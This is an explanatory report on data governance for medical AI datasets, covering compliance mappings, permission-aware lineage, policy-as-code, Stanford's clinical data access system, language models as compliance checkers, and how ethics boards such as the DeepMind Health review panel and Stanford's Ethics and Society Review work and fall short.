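NIST warns users of its own tables, "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables", and adds that the analysis can be subjective. Scarfone and colleagues give an example in which two NIST documents have nearly identical sentences about managing identities, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only overlap when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

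Mappings are especially unreliable when a team combines two of them. Suppose a HIPAA clause matches parts one to four of a ten-part NIST control, and an ISO clause matches parts seven to ten. Both clauses appear beside the same control, but they don't overlap, so a company that meets the ISO clause has done nothing towards meeting the HIPAA one.

A mapping compares two texts, so it also can't show where the company applies its procedure. The procedure may cover the image platform but not a copy of the X-rays on an engineer's test server. HHS similarly says of its 2016 mapping that using the Cybersecurity Framework "does not guarantee HIPAA compliance".

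### Recording permission as well as movement

Most lineage tools record where data came from, how software changed it and which model used it. The people Wang and Groth interviewed criticised common machine learning platforms for leaving out the data's purpose, legal basis and retention rules. Adding one field from a new source, or using a longer history of the same data, can change all three. One participant wanted tools that explain "the compliance story, not just the technical one".

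The Dublin company could attach a few extra facts to each source.

| Source | Permission | Permitted use | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent and Porto | Patients' explicit consent | Collapsed-lung software | Erase on request |
| Ohio | Licence for de-identified X-rays | Any imaging product | No re-identification or resale |
| Texas | Licence for de-identified X-rays | Any chest imaging product | Monthly access review; delete when the contract ends, apart from archived test X-rays |
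| Oregon | Business associate agreement | Any product, after de-identification | Identifiable originals only for the de-identification work |

When the company combines sources, it can use the result only for purposes that all of them permit, which here means only collapsed-lung software. The same restriction should apply to anything the company calculates from the X-rays, such as the embeddings it uses to find similar images.

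If an engineer later proposes a detector for broken ribs, an ordinary lineage record would list 50,000 X-rays as available. The extra columns show that the 10,000 from Ghent and Porto need new consent or another lawful basis.

The company can use the same records for its dataset documentation. Many teams write a datasheet, which explains how they collected and labelled the data and what it is suitable for. A good datasheet can serve as evidence for an auditor checking Article 10 and for an FDA reviewer. But when the company erases Els Maes's four X-rays, any total typed in by hand will be wrong. It is safer for software to fill in the counts, dates and sources from the dataset, while people write the parts that need judgement, such as known weaknesses.

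### Rules that software can check

Once permissions are in a structured form, software can enforce some of them, an approach called policy-as-code. Before a training job starts, a program might check that the engineer's account passed the latest review, every source permits the stated purpose, no permission has expired, and the team has completed all erasure requests. For the rib detector, the program would stop the job and list the 10,000 X-rays.

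NIST publishes its control catalogue in formats that software can read, so teams don't have to retype it. Software is good at checking dates, account lists, missing fields and totals, but it can't decide whether patients understood a consent form or whether a safeguard is "reasonable and appropriate". Its checks also depend on accurate permission records. If someone wrongly marks the Ghent X-rays as suitable for any product, the program will approve every misuse of them.

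Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, propose a hospital system with one central layer of machine-checked rules for HIPAA, the GDPR, the AI Act and several ISO standards. They report large cuts in manual documentation, but these come from simulations on synthetic data, and they work for the company behind the design. Their prototype is evidence that such a layer can be built, but not that it would save time in a real hospital.

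Small teams may do better with a good questionnaire. Jenko, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, turned EU and US rules into separate questionnaires for developers of medical AI and for organisations that use it.

### Stanford's self-service system

*Compliant Self Service Access to Secondary Use Clinical Data at Stanford Medicine* (Weber, Pallas and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system that combines several of these ideas. It gives Stanford researchers access to records from an adult hospital and a children's hospital.

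The whole repository operates under a research protocol that Stanford's IRB approved, with a waiver of patients' consent and HIPAA authorisation. The board renews the protocol every year. At first, researchers could only count patients who met certain criteria. Stanford spent several years working out safeguards with its privacy and research compliance offices before giving researchers access to the charts.

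A researcher who wants to read charts now goes through these steps.

1. The researcher describes the study in Stanford's system for ethics applications.
2. From inside that application, the researcher opens a privacy form, which asks what patient information the study needs, why, and whether any of it will cross a border. The researcher agrees to rules on handling the data and signs.
3. The system copies the answers into the ethics application, where the researcher can't edit them.
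4. The privacy office checks whether the requested data fits the stated purpose, and can refuse.
5. The IRB panel approves the study.
6. When the researcher saves a group of patients for review, the software checks that the privacy form is still valid. It can look up the status of the ethics approval in real time.

The form is a good example of collecting evidence once, because the privacy office and the ethics board both use it. The last step is just as important because it blocks the researcher's access when an approval expires, which can go unnoticed on paper.

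Stanford's software can also replace names and hospital numbers with codes that are unique to each study. It shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, up to 30 in either direction but never zero. If a patient's dates move forward 11 days, a stay from 12 to 19 October becomes 23 to 30 October. The stay still lasts seven days, and researchers can still study seasonal patterns.

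Stanford classes coded data as moderate or high risk, not as de-identified, and puts free text and medical images in the high-risk group. Researchers can keep the data only on systems that meet Stanford's security standards, and need a separate risk assessment to move it elsewhere. A download that includes identifiers may require an interview. The software logs activity for audits and adds "confidential" to the names of downloaded files.

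Weber and colleagues report steady growth in users and projects, but not how many requests the privacy office refused, how much time researchers saved, or whether any data leaked. People evidently find the system convenient enough to use, though these results can't show whether it made Stanford's handling of data more compliant.

Other hospitals would find Stanford's approach hard to copy quickly. Stanford had been building its repository for years, and Weber and colleagues call the surrounding compliance process "surprisingly complex". Stanford also had one privacy office and one IRB process for the whole repository, whereas the Belgian brain tumour project had ethics committee approval but nobody in charge of all the collections.

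### Language models as compliance checkers

Checking hundreds of documents against a rule is tedious, and language models are an obvious tool for it. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested models on 1,891 software requirements from ten documents. Experts had linked 243 of them to one of ten HIPAA safeguards, such as automatic logoff. The models had to decide whether a given requirement matched a given safeguard.

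The researchers scored the models with F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of reported matches that are right and recall *R* is the share of true matches that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, so a model can't get a high score just by reporting only the likeliest matches.

| Training data | Best F1 | Tested on |
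|---|---|---|
| GDPR contracts | 0.86 | GDPR contracts |
| HIPAA examples only | 0.56 | HIPAA |
| HIPAA examples and all the GDPR data | 0.70 | HIPAA |
| HIPAA examples and a selected half of the GDPR data | 0.87 | HIPAA |

The HIPAA training set had only 394 pairs of texts, compared with 362,317 for the GDPR. Some of the GDPR data helped a great deal, such as a contract clause about shutting down inactive sessions, which is close to HIPAA's rule on automatic logoff. Other examples shared only stock phrases such as "may include but not be limited to", which can teach a model to match wording instead of meaning. Choosing the most relevant examples therefore worked better than using all of them.

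The 0.87 is probably a little too high because it is the best of many combinations that the researchers tried on the same test data. But the models were old or small, with no more than about three billion parameters, so the scores are almost no guide to how well the much stronger models available in December 2026 would do.

Even a perfect model would show only that a document requires a control, such as automatic logoff, not that the control works. In the earlier laptop example, the company's documents banned downloads, but three accounts could still export files. A team can use a language model to find missing clauses and draft a crosswalk, but a person should check the matches, and someone still has to test the controls.

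### How the method fails

When a shared control fails, it affects every regime that relies on it. If nobody does the July access review, the company has a gap in its evidence for five regimes, rather than the one that a missed separate review would affect. It is therefore worth giving each shared control a deputy owner and an automatic reminder, which take little effort to set up.

Documents go out of date when teams keep them apart from the data they describe. Wang and Groth's participants described finding conflicting accounts of the same data in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis, and people often noticed the conflicts only during an audit. Each dataset version should have one authoritative record, with links to it from all other documentation.

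Some evidence cannot be recreated later. Suppose the owner skips the March and June access reviews, then prints the account list in September, just before the auditors arrive. The list shows only who has access in September, so unless the system kept a history, nobody can tell whether a former employee could open the X-rays in April. Signing the September list with a March date would be falsification, which is much worse than a missing review. The company should record the gap, check whatever logs it has, and do the next review on time.

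Companies can mistake certificates and completed tables for compliance. In a crosswalk, a table that matches a company's controls to clauses in different rules, a green cell may mean only that someone found a related clause. One way to check is to pick a cell and ask for last quarter's evidence that the control was carried out. A policy document alone doesn't show this, so the cell shouldn't be green.

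Dataset ownership often fails because the person responsible has no authority. According to Wang and Groth, infrastructure teams usually manage access permissions, which can leave some data too open and other data too hard to reach. If a dataset's owner can see that an account is unnecessary but can't get anyone to close it, the quarterly review identifies problems without getting them fixed. The company should set a deadline for removing access and name a manager who can enforce it.

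### Merging the rules at source

Regulators could reduce this work by agreeing on common rules or accepting one another's checks. Medical device regulators have gone furthest. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit covers ISO 13485 and the additional requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Canada requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to take part, and the FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its routine inspections. An EU notified body can consider a report but still has to do its own assessment. The EU and the United States also rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories.

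Shared audits work well when regulators need to check the same thing, such as whether a manufacturer controls its suppliers. They help much less across different areas of law, because a device auditor doesn't decide whether a hospital had a legal basis for sharing X-rays, and a data protection authority doesn't decide whether the images are labelled correctly. Harmonised standards under the AI Act should reduce duplicated documents, but only EN 18286 is finished.

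White's *Healthcare organizations tackle AI governance in fragmented regulatory environment* reports on a September 2026 discussion in which Ranjit Kumble, a data science executive at the drug company Pfizer, said that companies were preparing data separately for each AI project. He warned that this becomes unsustainable as projects multiply, and suggested that health care organisations agree on privacy safeguards and data management standards for lawmakers to refer to.

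A shared method for removing names from image headers, or a standard format for recording consent, would save each hospital and developer from inventing its own. A standard consent format would also make permission records easier to pass between organisations. But the companies writing such standards would have an interest in making them easy to meet, so patients and regulators should have a say too. Even with standardised records, a company would still have to check, for each new project, whether the patients' permission covers it.

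## How internal ethics boards add to what the law requires

A project can satisfy every law in a team's register and still need an ethics board's approval. The law requires some boards, and a team that skips their review breaks the law. Hospitals, universities and companies set up other boards voluntarily, and these can demand more than the law does. Staff often call both kinds "ethics", so they may not know which demands they can negotiate.

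### Review that the law requires

American institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of research scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In response, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A federal regulation called the Common Rule turns them into requirements for research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it to all their research on people. The FDA has similar rules for studies of drugs and devices, regardless of who funds them.

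An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It checks that the researchers have kept risks to participants low, that the benefits justify the remaining risks, and that participants give informed consent unless the board waives it.

Other countries have research ethics committees that do similar work. In Britain, a hospital that wants to share confidential records without consent can also apply for permission under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006.

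### What the required review leaves out

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom researchers interact with, or whose identifiable private information they use. A team that trains a model on properly de-identified X-rays isn't studying human subjects, so it usually needs no IRB review. The same usually applies to coded X-rays if an agreement keeps the key away from the researchers. The Common Rule also exempts much research on identifiable records that HIPAA already governs, although the team then needs patients' authorisations or a HIPAA waiver. A company that develops a product with its own money may be outside the Common Rule. The gap in required ethics review is narrower in Europe, where coded records often remain personal data and many countries require a committee to review research on them.

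When an IRB does review a project, it considers only some of the possible harms. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, cite the US health department's instruction that an IRB shouldn't weigh the possible long-term effects of applying a study's findings. An IRB can therefore ask whether the records used to build a cancer model might leak, but not whether insurers might use the model to refuse cover.

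Public datasets get even less attention. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Sony's AI research group, points out that research ethics rules treat publicly available data as minimal risk. A team that downloads a public collection of chest X-rays would probably need no review, even though Packhäuser's group showed that software can link patients in such a collection to their other X-rays.

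Organisations set up their own boards partly to fill this gap. A hospital's data access committee decides who may use its data and on what conditions. A company's ethics board reviews its own projects, and a funder can require an ethics review before it pays a grant.

### How a board tightens a rule

Suppose the Ohio hospital that supplies X-rays to the Dublin company sets up a data access committee before renewing the licence. Its members are a radiologist, a nurse, the privacy officer, a statistician and two former patients. The X-rays are de-identified, so HIPAA lets the hospital license them without asking anyone, but the committee wants more than HIPAA requires.

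| What the law allows | What the committee asks for |
|---|---|
| Sharing de-identified X-rays without telling patients | Notices in the clinic, and three months in which patients can opt out |
| Selling the finished software to almost anyone | No sales to insurers |
| Licensing the X-rays without any test for bias | Results by sex, age and ethnicity before each release |
| Using the X-rays for any imaging product | Collapsed-lung software only, with a new application for anything else |

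The hospital has to run the opt-out before it de-identifies the X-rays. If 3% of 15,000 patients opt out, the company loses data from 450 patients, which hardly matters unless most of them belong to one group. If the committee insisted on signed consent and only 40% of patients replied, the company would lose data from at least 9,000, and the remaining sample would be less representative.

Even without the committee's condition, the FDA and, from August 2028, the AI Act will require the company to look at subgroup results for its medical device. The condition would also cover software that no device regulator reviews, such as a program that schedules X-ray appointments.

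Andrews and colleagues go further on reuse in their advice on photographs of people used to test computer vision for bias. They advise teams not to repurpose existing datasets, and to write a purpose statement before collecting any data, saying why they need it, who may use it and for what. They also say everyone in the dataset should give informed consent and have an easy way to withdraw it, and that representatives of these people could sit on a board that decides on new uses. If applied strictly to medicine, the advice against repurposing would rule out most hospital datasets, because hospitals take X-rays to treat patients. The purpose statement is easier to adopt, and a committee could use it to notice early if the company's plans had changed.

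A committee can also refuse a lawful project. Suppose the hospital's managers want software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that clinics can double-book those slots. This counts as ordinary health care operations under HIPAA. But patients without a car miss more appointments, so the software would give the longest waits to people who already struggle to reach the hospital. The committee might reject the plan and suggest using the same predictions to offer those patients lifts.

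### How a voluntary demand becomes enforceable

When an internal ethics board demands subgroup results, at first only the board can enforce the demand, and it may forget to. The demand becomes harder to ignore as people copy it into other documents.

| Where the demand appears | Who can enforce it | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's minutes | The committee | It refuses the next application |
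| Hospital's licence | The hospital | It ends the licence, and the company has to delete the X-rays |
| Company's quality procedures | Auditors and FDA inspectors | They cite the company for not following its own procedure |
| Company's website | The Federal Trade Commission | It treats a broken promise as deception |

If the company holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the hospital's security conditions also enter that standard's yearly cycle.

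A badly worded demand from an ethics board is harder to correct once it is written into a licence. If the licence requires good results for "every ethnic group" and the test set has only 14 patients from one group, the company can't show reliable results for that group but is still in breach. A better clause would require results for every group with at least 100 patients and a list of the smaller groups.

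DeepMind, Google's AI company, promised on its website that health data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The company probably meant that Google wouldn't combine patients' records with their search histories. But in a later project on mammograms, DeepMind planned to use Google's cloud service. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), which the company had set up to scrutinise its health work, warned that some people might think DeepMind had already broken the promise, and urged the company to explain in simple language what it meant.

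### DeepMind Health and the Royal Free

The panel's history shows what a voluntary board can and can't do. The Court of Appeal set out the background in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). In September 2015, the Royal Free trust, which runs several London hospitals, agreed to send patient records to Google for Streams, an app DeepMind was building to alert doctors to acute kidney injury (sudden kidney damage). That October, the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people, some with free-text notes, and a live feed continued until September 2017. The agreement also let Google and DeepMind use the data for purposes beyond direct patient care.

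Nobody asked for the patients' consent or told them, and the trust didn't apply for permission under section 251. According to Google's evidence, the testers used the records of only 200 to 300 patients. If so, the trust sent more than 5,000 records for each one the testers used. The patients' lawyers argued that testing involved all 1.6 million patients' records, and the court didn't have to decide who was right.

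In November 2015, DeepMind got approval from an NHS research ethics committee for a separate project that would have used machine learning to predict kidney injury, but it never pursued that project. Streams used no AI and displayed alerts from a standard NHS formula. The ethics review therefore covered the project that sounded more worrying, but not the transfer that caused the scandal.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with the law, partly because it hadn't adequately informed patients (ICO's *Royal Free* (2017)). The ruling was against the trust, which was the data controller, and the regulator asked it to sign a formal undertaking to change its practices. This included commissioning an independent audit (King's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*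 (2018)). The law firm that carried out the audit concluded in May 2018 that the trust hadn't breached its duty of confidence, because testing Streams could count as part of patients' direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, disagreed.

The patients got no compensation. Andrew Prismall, one of them, sued on behalf of all 1.6 million, and in December 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the High Court's decision to dismiss the claim. This kind of group claim can proceed only if every member has a realistic chance of winning, including someone whose record held only trivial facts they had already made public. The court stressed that it wasn't ruling on whether individual patients had valid claims.

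### What the panel could do

DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, after the transfer of patient data but before the press reported on that transfer. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the nine reviewers had an annual budget of £50,000, chose their own experts and signed no secrecy agreements. They only had to publish a yearly report. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

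The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion, which found that DeepMind had acted only as the hospital's processor and hadn't broken its contract. They also hired security testers, who found 11 weaknesses, none of them serious. The reviewers criticised the original agreement as unclear and asked DeepMind to publish all future contracts with public bodies. DeepMind and the trust had already replaced the agreement in November 2016, after criticism in *New Scientist* and other media.

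In June 2018, the panel published 12 principles that deliberately went beyond the law, such as taking no excessive profits from the public sector and making sure patients benefit from what the company learns from their data. It reported that every contract it had read clearly restricted how DeepMind could use the data. But it asked whether the company's other commitments would survive a new chief executive or an order from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and urged DeepMind to find ways to make them last.

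Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up as a result. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said that a panel focused on the UK was unlikely to suit an international business. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. The panel had written in 2017 that its access was "almost unfettered", so its members may have disagreed, or the situation may have changed.

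The regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to remain in place, but the panel had no such protection. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had done. A hospital that cares about a supplier's ethical promise should therefore put it in the contract, with a clause that binds any new owner.

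### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University gave its voluntary ethics board more power by tying it to grant funding. Since 2020, researchers who win certain AI grants from the university can't receive the funds until they complete an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, describe it as a four-step process.

1. With the grant proposal, the researchers submit a short statement of the project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them.
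2. The funding programme judges the proposals as usual and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of professors from fields such as medicine, computer science, philosophy and sociology reads the statements. It may raise other risks, suggest collaborators or ask for changes.
4. The panel sends the programme its recommendation. The programme keeps the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All of the large grants and 29% of the small ones went through at least one round of questions and answers. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. Bernstein told Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that this surprised him, because he had expected complaints about red tape.

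By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to a submission to the National Science Foundation by scholars at Stanford's AI institute and the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). These are the risks that came up most often.

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making inequalities worse | 60% |
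| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the model or tool | 34% |
| Leaving out the communities affected | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

Privacy ranked only fourth, although it takes up much of a medical dataset team's time. When researchers planned a tool to diagnose certain cancers, reviewers raised the possibility that known racial differences in cancer treatment would end up in the model. They also discussed whether insurers would use the tool to deny claims, which an IRB would have had little reason to consider.

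The high figure for bias may mean that four in five projects had a real problem, or that reviewers flag bias almost every time because it is nearly always possible. The figures don't show how many of these risks the researchers later reduced.

### A lighter process for small firms

A company with 12 employees can't assemble an ethics board of professors, so Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, propose a process that the development team runs itself. They designed it between January and May 2025 with Medical Timeseries Networks, a small American company that makes medical AI.

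SAFE-AI has four phases. In the first, discovery, the team checks whether the project uses regulated data and whether its results will affect people outside the company, such as patients or doctors. If they won't, the work goes ahead without further ethical review. Otherwise the team moves on to assessment and, before building anything, sets three kinds of test:

- **Acceptance criteria:** for example, at least 95% accuracy in detecting a condition.
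- **Fairness metrics:** for example, whether the model misses the condition more often in women than in men.
- **Transparency metrics:** whether users can understand a prediction and how likely it is to be wrong.

The team also considers the consequences of each kind of error. In the development phase it builds the model and integrates it into the product, and in the monitoring phase it watches how the product performs. Even a minor change to the model counts as a new version, and the team repeats the original tests. When the Dublin company retrains its software without Els Maes's X-rays, for instance, it would check again that the new model works equally well for men and women.

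The checklists are practical. In one example, the team checks the balance between men and women in the raw data, each training and test set, the model's accuracy and the final recommendations to patients. A small firm could do this in an afternoon if its data includes patients' sex.

The weakest part of the review process is its exemption for internal work, which includes exploratory research. Teams often choose their hospitals, discard difficult cases and write their labelling instructions during this research, and those choices are hard to change by the time the product reaches patients. A small firm could fix this by starting the review whenever a dataset might later be used in a product.

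SAFE-AI also has no independent reviewer. The people who want to release the model help choose its pass marks, and nobody outside the team can block the release. A firm could ask a doctor from a customer hospital to approve the pass marks, which would take a few hours per release. Nemteanu and colleagues planned to try the process on two of the company's projects, recording the hours spent, the number of fairness metrics and the staff's opinions. They reported no results, and none of those measures would show whether patients benefited.

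### Delay and inconsistent decisions

The most common complaint about ethics boards is that they slow work down. Van Scharen and colleagues found that even legally required research ethics committees in Belgium had limited capacity to assess studies based on data. A voluntary board adds another wait, and if it meets monthly and sends a project back once, the team may lose two months.

Stanford reviews only the proposals that the programme already wants to fund, which saves the panel time, and 71% of the small grants needed no further round of review. Reviewing at this stage works because researchers have to wait for the funder's decision anyway. A company that updates its dataset every week would benefit less, and would do better to agree in advance which changes need the board's review, as device makers do for dataset changes.

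Boards also disagree with one another. Suppose a team needs data from five hospitals, and each hospital's board has a 90% chance of approving the project. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even if all five approve, they may set different conditions, and the combined dataset has to meet all of them. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single IRB, but no similar rule applies to voluntary boards.

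Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a hospital whose patients have been mistreated by researchers has cause to be stricter, but some of it probably reflects who is on the committee. For *Evaluating AI adoption in healthcare*, Olawade, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2025) interviewed six people who oversee the use of patient data at hospitals in Kent, in England. Their knowledge of AI varied widely, and they wanted clearer rules and national oversight, though six people in one county can't represent the whole health service. Hospitals could share a standard application form and a list of typical conditions for approval, and still make their own decisions.

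### Power and publicity

Critics also say that a company board has only as much power as the company gives it. DeepMind's panel could publish criticism but couldn't stop a project or prevent its own closure. In the same month that the press reported the end of the panel's work, Google cancelled a new external council on AI ethics after criticism of some of its members. Stanford's panel has more influence because researchers don't receive grant money until it finishes its review, but it can't affect research that needs no grant.

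A powerless board may do harm if it makes a company look more careful than it is. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that internal compliance offices can come to exist mainly for show. They think Stanford's review has the advantage that it can change whatever doesn't work, because no regulation sets its procedure. The same freedom also lets an organisation weaken its board without telling anyone.

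DeepMind's panel is hard to dismiss as publicity, because it published its criticisms and its members were free to talk to the press. A company that only lists distinguished advisers on its website is more suspect. Outsiders could judge a board better if it published how many projects it reviewed, changed and refused each year. They could also check whether the company can change the board's rules without the board's agreement.

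There is a good case, at least in principle, that ethics boards protect trust. DeepMind's panel noted that the English health service dropped care.data, a plan to collect patients' records more widely, after heavy public criticism of sharing data with companies. In the Royal Free case, the panel's lawyers found that DeepMind had complied with its contract, but that didn't calm the public. A committee with two former patients might have asked in 2015 why the app needed the records of 1.6 million people, though it is unclear whether the hospital would have listened.

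### Whether boards change outcomes

The best evidence comes from AI conferences, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) collected 47,893 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, including 2,498 that reviewers had flagged. It then compared the submitted and later versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and then appeared elsewhere.

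| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 substantial changes included removing identifiers, restricting access to data, and adding consent or IRB review. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process".

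The 17% could overstate or understate the effect of a flag. Some authors may have made their changes for other reasons, and others may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which this method would miss. Some flags were probably mistaken, and authors were right to ignore those. The study also covers AI research in general, and only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview.

Stanford's much higher figure of 58% counts changes that researchers reported themselves, perhaps hoping for another grant from the same programme, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared the papers directly. Timing could also explain part of the gap. Stanford's panel comments before the researchers have the money, when changing a dataset may mean editing a paragraph of the proposal. Conference reviewers usually comment after the team has collected the data and run the experiments.

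Neither study had a comparison group or shows whether patients were better off. A funder could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning half of its medical AI projects to an early ethics review, then comparing the two groups' datasets two years later on subgroup results, complaints and forced deletions. The other half would still go through the legally required review, so no patient would lose legal protection.

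Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that concerns aren't lost after a rejection. The same problem arises with hospital data access committees, because a company refused by one committee can apply to another hospital without mentioning the refusal. Asking about earlier refusals and the reasons for them would add one line to the application form.
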